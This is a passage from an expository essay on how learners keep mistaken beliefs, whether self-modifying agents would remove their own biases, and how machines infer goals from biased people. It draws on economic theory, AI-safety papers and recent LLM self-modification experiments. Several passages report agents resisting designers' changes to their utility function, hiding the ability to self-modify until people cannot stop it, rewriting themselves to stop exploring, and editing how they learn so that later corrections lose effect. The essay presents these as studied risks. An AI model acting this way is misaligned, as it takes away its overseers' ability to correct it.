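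Behaviour may never settle, however. In another of their examples, a seller can charge either 2 or 10. Customers would buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. But the seller's model doesn't allow for demand that falls this steeply. If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting hypothesis would predict sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller would switch. If the seller always charged 10, every hypothesis that fit would predict higher revenue at 2. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 10, the wrong price, one time in 36. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that an agent's long-run beliefs depend on how often it has taken each action, and that these frequencies can settle even when the actions do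 not. In some cases the frequencies also keep changing.

A false model doesn't always lead to bad choices. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who face a tax rate that rises with income and wrongly believe that it is constant. The first assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, mistakes the average rate for the rate on the next unit earned, and so works too hard. The second assumes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. This model is also false, but it gives the right rate near the income the worker earns, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort.

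A wider model would also correct the instructor's mistake. Esponda and Pouzo note that if the instructor allowed that a first performance might predict the second only partly, or not at all, he would learn the truth about both the students and the feedback from experience.

### Overconfidence that learning makes worse

A bias about one thing can distort what an agent learns about another. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, modelled an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it is. The agent learns from its results how favourable its conditions are. In one example, a manager overrates their own talent. When the team does worse than expected, the manager concludes that the others are weak and takes over more of their work. The team then does worse still, which seems to confirm the manager's low opinion of it.

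The following illustration uses the form of their model with invented numbers. An agent's average output depends on its ability a, its conditions b and its effort e:

output = a + b − (e − b)²/8

The best effort equals b, so the agent sets e to whatever it believes b is. Its true ability is 1, but it is certain that its ability is 2. The true value of b, the conditions, is 5, and the agent starts with the correct belief about it. In each round the agent keeps its effort fixed long enough to learn its average output, then revises its belief about b to explain the result.

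| Round | Effort | Average output | New belief about b | Error in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 5.90 | 3.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 5.85 | 3.85 | 1.15 |
| Long run | 3.83 | 5.83 | 3.83 | 1.17 |

In the first round the agent expects an output of 7 and gets 6. It can't attribute the shortfall to its ability, so it lowers its estimate of b. That leads it to choose the wrong effort, which reduces its output and lowers the estimate further. If the agent couldn't change its effort, the error would stay at 0.90 and its output at 6. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating, because the agent ends up with worse beliefs and worse results when it can act on what it learns.

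The error also grows when mistakes do more harm. If the last term of the formula were (e − b)²/5, the long-run error would be 1.38. In this model, higher stakes make the agent's results worse, and the agent blames the conditions for that too, although one might expect higher stakes to teach it faster.

Nothing in the agent's ordinary experience reveals the mistake. In the long run it expects an average output of 2 + 3.83, or 5.83, and gets it. Heidhues and colleagues proved that even the random variation around this average will match what the agent expects. It would discover a problem only by trying a different level of effort. At an effort of 5, for example, it would expect an output of 5.66 and get 6. But it has no reason to try, since it already believes its current effort is best.

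An underconfident agent fares better. If the same agent believed its ability was 0, it would do better than it expected in the first round and overestimate b by 1.17. It would then work too hard, and the disappointing results would bring its estimate back down, leaving a final error of 0.90. Heidhues and colleagues proved for this form of model that an underconfident agent can never lose more output than the amount by which it underrates itself. An overconfident agent's loss, by contrast, can be many times its overconfidence.

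Overconfidence does no lasting harm when the outcome depends only on the sum of a person's ability and the conditions they face. If a team's output depends on everyone's combined talent, an overconfident manager will underrate the others by exactly enough to get the total right. The manager then chooses the right effort despite being wrong about both their own talent and the others'.

One objection is that the agent's certainty about its own ability is unrealistic, since a reasonable learner would eventually doubt itself. Heidhues and colleagues reply that psychologists find people extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also show that even an agent that starts out unsure of its ability becomes overconfident and reaches the same false belief about its conditions if it consistently overestimates its own contribution.

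Experiments with people give the theory some support. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, gave people tests that were marked incorrectly and tracked what they came to believe about the marker's accuracy. They found no effect in underconfident people, for whom the theory predicts that learning corrects itself. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that biased people formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment and gather new information did not help and sometimes made matters worse.

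### Errors under a correct model

The overconfident agent fails because its hypotheses leave out its true ability. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved that even an agent open to every possibility often fails to find the truth when it chooses its own data.

In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action x and sees an outcome y:

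y = α + βx + noise

The agent knows that the relationship between x and y is a straight line and that the noise follows a normal distribution. It doesn't know the intercept α or the slope β, but its prior rules out no value of either, and it updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose x is a firm's advertising, y is its sales, α is the sales it would make without advertising, and β is the return on each unit of advertising. If advertising costs x²/2, the most profitable amount is β, so the firm sets x to its current estimate of β.

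To learn the slope β, the firm needs to try different values of x. If it always advertised the same amount, it would learn its average sales at that amount but nothing about how sales respond to advertising. Suppose the true values of α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It therefore chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8, which is also 90, so the firm sees no sign that its beliefs are wrong. It earns a profit of 58 per period, when it could earn 60.

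The firm keeps adjusting its advertising as its estimates change, and each adjustment reveals a little about the slope. The information gained is roughly the square of the gap between the new advertising level and the average of past levels. A small gap produces little information, so the estimate and the next advertising level hardly change. The gap therefore tends to shrink, and it can shrink so fast that the total information stays finite. For instance, if the gap halved every period, the squares would never add up to more than 4/3 of the first one.

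Kaji and colleagues proved that this happens under two conditions. Let h(a, b) be the action the agent would take if it were certain that the intercept was a and the slope was b.

- The agent's rule for choosing actions must be smooth when it is nearly certain, so that a small change in belief causes a small change in action.
- The rule must also satisfy h_b ≠ h × h_a at the true values, where h_a and h_b are the rates at which the action changes with a and b. This means that the action responds to changes in the estimated slope that leave the predicted outcome of the current action the same.

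The advertising rule meets both conditions because h equals b, so h_b is 1 and h_a is 0. When both conditions hold, the agent has no chance of learning the truth completely, except at a set of true values that has probability zero. The theorem does not give the size of the final error, which may be small.

In this model, the agent's responsiveness to its beliefs makes the gap shrink. That makes the second condition surprising, since one might expect a responsive agent to explore more. Each period multiplies the gap by a random factor that averages about 1, and repeatedly multiplying a quantity by such a factor usually makes it smaller. For example, a sum that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 percent of where it began. Agents can still learn the truth under some rules that break the second condition, such as choosing x so that the predicted outcome always equals a fixed target.

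Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers for 5,000 periods. All started with the same unbiased prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in their luck. By the end, experience had biased their estimates, with 56 percent overestimating their baseline sales and 44 percent underestimating them. Their estimates of the slope had practically stopped changing.

The result is consistent with the earlier conditions for washing out. The prior gives weight to the truth, but the agent's own choices stop producing data that could distinguish the truth from the alternatives. The result also does not require the certainty that Heidhues and colleagues assumed. An agent open to revising its view of its own ability can stay near the overconfident belief if its prior is concentrated closely enough around that belief.

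In a companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) studied agents that plan ahead and will give up some profit now in order to learn. The failure remains for any such agent that values future payoffs even slightly less than present ones. Once its beliefs are nearly settled, a small experiment sacrifices very little profit, but the information it brings is worth very little too, so the agent stops experimenting too soon to learn the truth. Only an infinitely patient agent would have reason to continue.

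Some well-known learning methods, such as Thompson sampling, do eventually find the best action. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such methods explore more than is in an impatient agent's interest. Kaji and colleagues add that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could also change the result.

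### From ideal learners to trained networks

Automated pricing and bidding systems come closest to the agents in these theorems. Kaji and colleagues apply their result to such systems, including AI agents instructed to maximise profit in each period. A firm could avoid the trap by having its system vary prices at random from time to time. But the proof covers only cases where the relationship is a straight line that never changes and no competitors respond.

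Neural networks, including language models, differ more from an ideal learner. Nobody writes down a network's hypotheses or its prior. Training adjusts the network's connections in small steps to reduce the error on each batch of examples, which only loosely resembles Bayes' rule. Engineers therefore can't easily check whether a network gives the true hypothesis any weight, or whether training will find the best hypothesis the network can represent.

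The order of the data matters too. An ideal learner draws the same conclusion from a set of coin tosses whatever order it sees them in. But a network that trains on one body of text and then another usually keeps more of the second, so finetuning can change a habit that far more pretraining data supported. The theorems also describe what happens as data grows without end, whereas training stops at some point. Heidhues and colleagues say that their proofs don't establish how quickly beliefs converge, even for an agent with no bias.

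For a language model in pretraining, the "truth" in these theorems is whatever people write, including their fallacies. The usual measure of error is, apart from a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of that text and the model's predictions. More data could therefore remove the effect of an odd starting point in the network but leave the human bias in place.

Finally, the learners in the theorems never stop learning, but developers usually fix a language model's connections before they release it. A user's correction may change the model's answers for the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't change the network unless developers include it in later training. That training may use text that other models wrote, whereas the theorems are about a single learner that gets its data from the world.

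## Whether an agent would edit out its own bias

Some errors survive any amount of experience, either because nothing the agent sees exposes them or because of how it weighs what it sees. An agent that could read and rewrite its own program would have another way to lose a bias. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's plan for 14 built-in biases would prevent this by forbidding the machine to improve itself. Most research on what an agent would do if it could rewrite itself is mathematical, but researchers have recently begun to test language models too.

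### Flaws that correct themselves and flaws that don't

An agent might edit out its own bias because the bias keeps it from achieving its goals. Suppose a chess program overrates its knights and so loses games it could have won. If its goal is to win and it can edit its own code, it has a reason to correct this error and any other that makes it less likely to win. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) report in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that theorists often assume an AGI would either start out rational or modify itself to become so.

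Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts this argument only for some flaws. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), he expects a self-improving AI to overcome problems such as losing to people at poker, misunderstanding general relativity or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. Goals are different, because the agent uses them to decide which changes count as improvements. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would likewise choose to keep that goal.

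A trait is reflectively stable if an agent that has it would keep it when rewriting itself or designing a successor. An agent can be content with a trait that isn't reflectively stable. For example, an agent that settles for any option that is good enough, as Herbert Simon thought people do, would accept a successor that also settles, but it might equally accept one that always looks for the best option, since that would be good enough too.

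Arithmetic slips are unstable in this sense. Correct sums make almost any goal easier to reach, so an agent that notices a slip will want to fix it.

Whether an agent would correct a wrong belief depends on the belief. An agent that keeps mispredicting experiments has a reason to improve its predictions. But it judges the evidence by its prior, and Yudkowsky points out that a Bayesian agent will want its successors to have the same prior, updated on what it has learnt. Heidhues and colleagues model a manager who is certain they have a talent they lack. That manager would build the same certainty into a successor, because they believe they have the talent.

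Odd preferences are the most stable. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this goal, it sees that keeping the goal will lead to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants.

An agent that could rewrite itself might keep or remove some traits. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a rough guide to the value of information. An AI with no attachment to its curiosity might remove it once the AI could calculate that value directly. An agent might also remove the confirmation bias that helped simulated agents, since the bias only made up for noise in their choices and the agent might be able to reduce the noise instead. But it would first have to recognise the bias, and its inflated estimates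 would make its choices look better than they were.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Impatience is a useful test case because the calculation is short. People tend to value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and short delays reduce its value especially steeply. The simplest formula for this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, gives a reward of size r the value:

value = r / (1 + days)

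Suppose an agent can have either 10 units in 10 days or 15 units in 12 days. Today it values the 10 at 0.91 and the 15 at 1.15, so it plans to wait for the 15. Ten days later, the 10 is available immediately and worth 10, while the 15 is still two days away and worth 5, so the agent takes the 10. Its preference flips three days before the smaller reward is due, when each option is worth 2.5.

Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. If that fraction is 10 percent, 15 units are worth as much as 12.15 units two days earlier, whether the earlier date is today or next week. An exponential agent would therefore wait for the 15 as planned.

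The hyperbolic agent gains by preventing its later self from giving in. Today it values waiting 0.24 more than giving in, so it would give up as much as that now to remove the choice. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of someone who commits to cleaning their room tomorrow by promising a roommate $1,000 if they don't. An agent that could edit itself could remove the bias more directly, but it would do so only if it foresaw its change of mind. A naive agent would expect to stick to its plan and see nothing to fix.

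One might expect the agent to turn itself into an exponential discounter. Miller and Yampolskiy show that it has a better option by its own standards. It wants its later self to make the trade-offs it would make today, so it gives that later self today's weights:

value = r / (1 + days + m)

Here m is the number of days since the rewrite. On day 10, the 10 units are worth 10/11 and the 15 units are worth 15/13, the same as on day 0, so the agent waits.

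A successor that discounts exponentially would sometimes act against the wishes of the agent that built it. Suppose that on day 50 the successor can take 10 units immediately or wait two days for 11. The original agent, weighing both options on day 0, slightly prefers the 11, which it values at 0.208 against 0.196 for the 10. A successor that discounts by 10 percent a day would value the 11 at only 8.9 on day 50, so it would take the 10.

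The table shows how much of its value a reward loses if it arrives tomorrow instead of today.

| Agent | On day 0 | On day 10 | On day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, never rewritten | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hyperbolic, with weights frozen on day 0 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| Exponential, at 10 percent a day | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Rewriting itself makes the agent consistent but keeps its bias towards day 0. On that day it still prefers 10 units at once to 29 units in two days. It becomes very patient later only because, on day 0, it cared little about the difference between one distant day and the next. The outcome also depends on when the agent can first rewrite itself. If that were day 10, with the 10 units already on offer, it would take them and keep a bias towards day 10 instead.

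Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself. Its makers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It could constrain its later self in other ways, such as making that self less intelligent or corrupting the information it receives. It might also hide its ability to change until people could no longer stop it, or put off the rewrite because something else was more urgent. They also consider relativity, because a rule that counts the days since the rewrite needs a clock, and clocks can run at different speeds.

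An agent's behaviour can also become consistent without any change to its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 1 percent a day, for example, it could borrow 14.70 units against the coming 15 and spend them immediately, so it would have no reason to settle for 10. Its preferences would still flip for rewards it couldn't borrow against.

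They also deny that hyperbolic discounting is irrational in the economic sense. Economists call an agent rational if it has complete and consistent preferences at each moment and acts on them, even if its later self disagrees. By that standard, the agent that freezes its weights is settling a disagreement with its later self rather than correcting an error.

### An agent that chooses perfectly

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions still pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put this argument into mathematical form and found that it holds only for some agents.

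At every step, an agent in their model can replace its policy, which is the rule it uses to pick actions, or its utility function, which measures how good outcomes are. They compared three designs:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how changes will affect its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | It changes its utility function so that everything gets the top score |
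| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | It is indifferent to changes, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | It makes only harmless changes |

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it reset its own utility function to give the maximum score whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would do this and lose interest in winning. A realistic agent would leave the function alone, because its present utility function rewards winning and it would foresee that it would play badly after the change.

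Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster.

This result applies to biases as well as goals. The optimal policy here is the best one by the agent's own utility function and beliefs, so the agent has no reason to remove a bias in either. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it. They also warn that an agent made to try apparently inferior actions from time to time may rewrite itself to stop, because these trials usually lower the utility it expects. Designers would then lose one way to correct errors that survive learning.

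The theorem doesn't cover a hyperbolic discounter. Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting, under which the agent and its later self agree on how to weigh rewards at different dates.

### An agent that makes small mistakes

Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents with four kinds of imperfection: they make slightly bad choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about their environment, or discount the future too heavily. For each kind, they worked out the most future value the agent could lose after running and rewriting itself for some time.

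The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward counts for γ times as much if it arrives one step later. If γ is 0.9, the most the agent can ever look forward to is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The worst-case losses at step t for the first two imperfections are:

imperfect choice: ε / γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1 / (1 − γ)

wrong utility function: 2ε / (1 − γ)

For imperfect choice, ε is the most total value the agent can lose by following its policy, as judged at the start. For a wrong utility function, ε is the largest error in the value that function gives to any single step. The table uses the paper's formulas for all four imperfections, with γ = 0.9.

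| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 short of the best | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The loss from imperfect choice can grow because the agent discounts future losses. At step 1, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts for only 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.0097, which is within the agent's 0.01 margin of error. The agent may therefore adopt a successor that will behave well for 44 steps and then waste a tenth of what it could earn. A successor that wastes everything from step 67 onward also falls within the margin. By then the successor is making the decisions, so the original agent can no longer prevent the loss. By contrast, an agent that cannot rewrite itself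 and always stays within 0.01 of the best choice would still be losing at most 0.01.

The agent with a wrong utility function still chooses perfectly according to that function. However far ahead it looks, it never adopts a successor that would do worse by that function, so the gap between what it pursues and what it should pursue doesn't widen. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.1 over the discounted future. The agent may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one by that much each, which gives the loss of 0.2. The losses from wrong beliefs and excessive impatience stay bounded for the same reason.

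Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. If γ is 0.8, the loss from imperfect choice can reach the ceiling of 5 by step 29.

These results complicate Yudkowsky's division. An agent should want to repair its slips, but of these four imperfections only slips in choosing can compound, because the agent relies on the same faulty choices when it repairs itself. The other three persist without growing.

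The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every agent of this kind will do so badly. To reach the bound, an agent must make exactly the changes that do the most harm within its margin of error. In their model, the agent can also make any change at any time, nobody can correct it, and it has no explicit knowledge of its own fallibility. They leave open whether an agent with such knowledge would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

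Whether the later losses matter depends on why the agent discounts. Someone who really cares less about the future loses at most 0.01, as valued today. But designers may add discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, they would still care about what happens at step 67.

An agent could test every change before accepting it, but no test can be perfect in general. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic checker that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A checker could avoid approving bad updates by rejecting everything, but then the agent would never improve.

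That update is contrived, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary checks usually fail. Moser and colleagues also show that designers can get a guarantee by limiting the length of the test and the number of candidates. But the guarantee covers only the test score, and they construct a chain of updates that each raise that score while lowering the agent's true performance.

An agent might also edit the way it learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent can change how it updates or which edits it accepts, it may keep performing well in the short term while later corrections lose their effect.

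### Tests on language models

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran an early test for cycles in the preferences of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models long since surpassed by newer ones. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. The researchers showed the models pairs of cards from Dominion, a deck-building game, and asked which they preferred.

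GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, across six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This fits the argument for self-repair, but the models only stated a choice and didn't change themselves. Preferences between cards also serve the goal of winning, so these cycles are more like mistakes than unusual goals. Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary. They worry that a model that removes inconsistencies from its preferences might also abandon the goals its developers gave it.

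*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested a wider range of models and measured how they discount delayed money. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. Among the models that gave consistent answers, hyperbolic curves fitted better as the models got larger, while exponential curves fitted worse. More capable models still showed this human pattern, although none of the models tested had a chance to rewrite itself.

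In the same study, models rated futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. That fits the idea that goals are reflectively stable, but the study doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

More recent experiments let models edit some of their own instructions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values to follow while they repeatedly improved a program. One statement was about valuing openness to change, and another was about valuing conservation, meaning caution and tradition. On a task of drawing a polygon under various constraints, every agent told to value openness outscored every agent told to value conservation.

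The researchers then let agents revise their values on this task at each round. The spread in scores across all the value statements and controls shrank to about a third. Agents that started with conservation did better than before, as one would expect from the argument for self-repair, but agents that started with openness did worse. So the agents weakened a helpful disposition as well as a harmful one. These values came from a text file rather than from training, which may have made them easier to give up.

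In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or stopped. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to improve itself, make itself happier or do whatever it liked. Across 54 runs, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. They usually appeared in the first version, and one run kept them through more than 100 revisions.

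The models' stated values stayed stable, but the models often judged their own changes poorly. Stroganov sampled changes from the runs where models were trying to improve, and had five of the six models compare answers written under their old and new prompts without knowing which was which. The sixth, Gemini-3 Pro, was no longer available. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

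| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o called one set of changes a "remarkable evolution", though they mostly swapped adjectives and section titles. Models usually relied on a single conversation for each test, and in 631 notes explaining their decisions, they never considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Ignoring chance is a flaw in reasoning rather than an odd goal, so a capable agent should want to remove it, but the models would have had to notice it first.

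Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction only three times, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The models also judged their own answers, so the comparisons show whether they could detect an improvement, not whether one existed. They could change only their prompts, so the networks that wrote and judged those prompts kept any biases they had acquired in training.

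## Machines that infer goals from biased people

An agent that could rewrite itself would have good reason to keep its goals, so a human bias in those goals would be especially hard to lose. Such a bias can enter through reward inference, in which a machine infers what people want from their choices or ratings. Engineers often use this method because it is hard to write down everything they want from a self-driving car or a chatbot. But people make mistakes, so the machine has to distinguish the choices that show what a person wants from those that are errors. If it mistakes an error for something the person wants, it will pursue that error as a goal.

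### One shopper, three explanations

Suppose an online shopper always buys the first item listed. A shopping assistant that is trying to learn the shopper's tastes could explain this in at least three ways:

- The shopper is rational and values getting whatever comes first.
- The shopper has ordinary tastes, such as liking coffee more than tea, but also has a position bias.
- The shopper hates getting whatever comes first, and is so perverse that they always choose what they like least.

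All three explanations predict the same purchases, even if the list is reordered, because each predicts that the shopper will take whichever item comes first. But the assistant should buy the first item for the first shopper, look for coffee for the second, and buy anything but the first item for the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation:

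p(R) = π

The machine can observe only a person's policy, meaning how the person acts in each situation. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner, a process for turning rewards into actions, that connects the two. The proof of this theorem is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. The shopper's purchases are therefore consistent with loving coffee, hating coffee or wanting to go bankrupt.

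More observation can't help, since the proof already assumes that the machine can correctly predict what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data could tell the theories apart, but either would do for making predictions. The choice between explanations of a person's behavior does matter, because the machine will act on the preferences it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward for which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

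### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. They found three explanations that are close to the shortest possible, but none is any use to an assistant:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the shopper |
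|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and takes the first item by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following π, 0 for anything else | Wants only to take the first item |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following π, 0 for anything else | Hates taking the first item, and always does it |

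No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. These three explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy. A realistic explanation has to add much more, such as the shopper's tastes and the exact strength of each bias. In one anchoring experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

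Even if the machine found the realistic explanation, simplicity wouldn't distinguish it from a reversed version. In that version, every reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it receives, so the behaviour is unchanged. The reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, but a machine that adopted it would work against everything the person wants.

The argument has some gaps. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, because nobody has written one down. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But they show that the problem remains under some other measures of simplicity, including ones that count running time.

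They conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't be learned from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, someone who sees a friend lose at chess usually assumes the friend was trying to win.

Looking inside the decision-maker could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and stays in the game. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that his hand is better. She would stay in either way, but her reasoning would rely on her cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell the difference, but would need a further assumption about what each part of it stood for.

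### Treating mistakes as noise

Most work on reward inference assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × reward)

This is the same softmax formula that made the simulated agents' choices partly random, and a higher β again means fewer slips. The formula is itself a normative assumption that rules out the perverse shopper, because a better option always has a higher probability of being chosen.

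The assumption works when people's errors are random, but it fails when they consistently favor one option. Suppose a shopper prefers coffee but buys tea nine times out of ten because the shop always lists it first. With β set to 1, the assistant will infer that the shopper values tea 2.2 points more than coffee, because e^2.2 is about 9, the ratio of tea to coffee purchases.

More purchases only make the assistant more certain that the shopper prefers tea. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, that tea is one point better and that coffee is one point better. Nine purchases of tea and one of coffee favour tea by about 3,000 to one, and eighteen and two favour it by almost 9 million to one. The assistant's model is misspecified, so more data cannot correct it. Shuffling the list would remove the false preference for tea, but the shopper would still usually buy whatever came first. They would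 buy coffee at most 55 percent of the time, and the assistant would conclude that they barely cared which they got.

The same error can reward manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and naively conclude that the buyers really like what they bought.

### Simulated people with known biases

It is hard to measure how much these errors matter with real people, because researchers don't know what the people really want either. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known goals and known biases. A rational planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situations it may lead to, and takes the best. The researchers altered one part of this calculation at a time:

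| Bias | How the simulated person departs from rational planning |
|---|---|
| Noise | Sometimes takes a worse action, as in the formula above |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Weighs gains and losses differently, and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment rather than the total |
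| Myopia | Gives too little weight to later rewards, or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future especially steeply |

The simulated people acted in 20 small random worlds, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible goals. A program then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the people's behavior.

When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it did far worse than when it modelled the true bias. It could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to see a larger one. The program takes the larger reward into account, so it infers that the person values the small one almost as much.

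When the program had an exact model of the person's bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every bias except prospect bias. With 30 observed steps, it learnt most from an optimist.

A biased person can reveal more about their goals because rational people with different goals often behave identically. In another of the simulated worlds, a rational person always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so their route doesn't show whether they value the smaller one. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward if they value it at all and ignores it otherwise.

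Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A rational person always chooses the better of two options, no matter how much better it is. A noisy person with a β of 1 chooses it 73 percent of the time when it is better by one point and 88 percent of the time when it is better by two, so how often they choose it also shows how much better it is.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their goal, so the program learnt almost nothing about their goals. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them reduced the program's uncertainty from four equally likely goals to the equivalent of about two.

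These benefits depend on the program knowing the bias, which the theorem shows it can't learn from behaviour alone. But the program often did better than it did with the noise assumption even when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for the other. Another limitation is that the simulated people had one bias each, whereas real people have a mixture that nobody has fully described.

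A simpler remedy is to keep the noise assumption but estimate β instead of guessing it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by first giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. The known goal supplies the information that is missing according to the theorem, provided that people adopt it and make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

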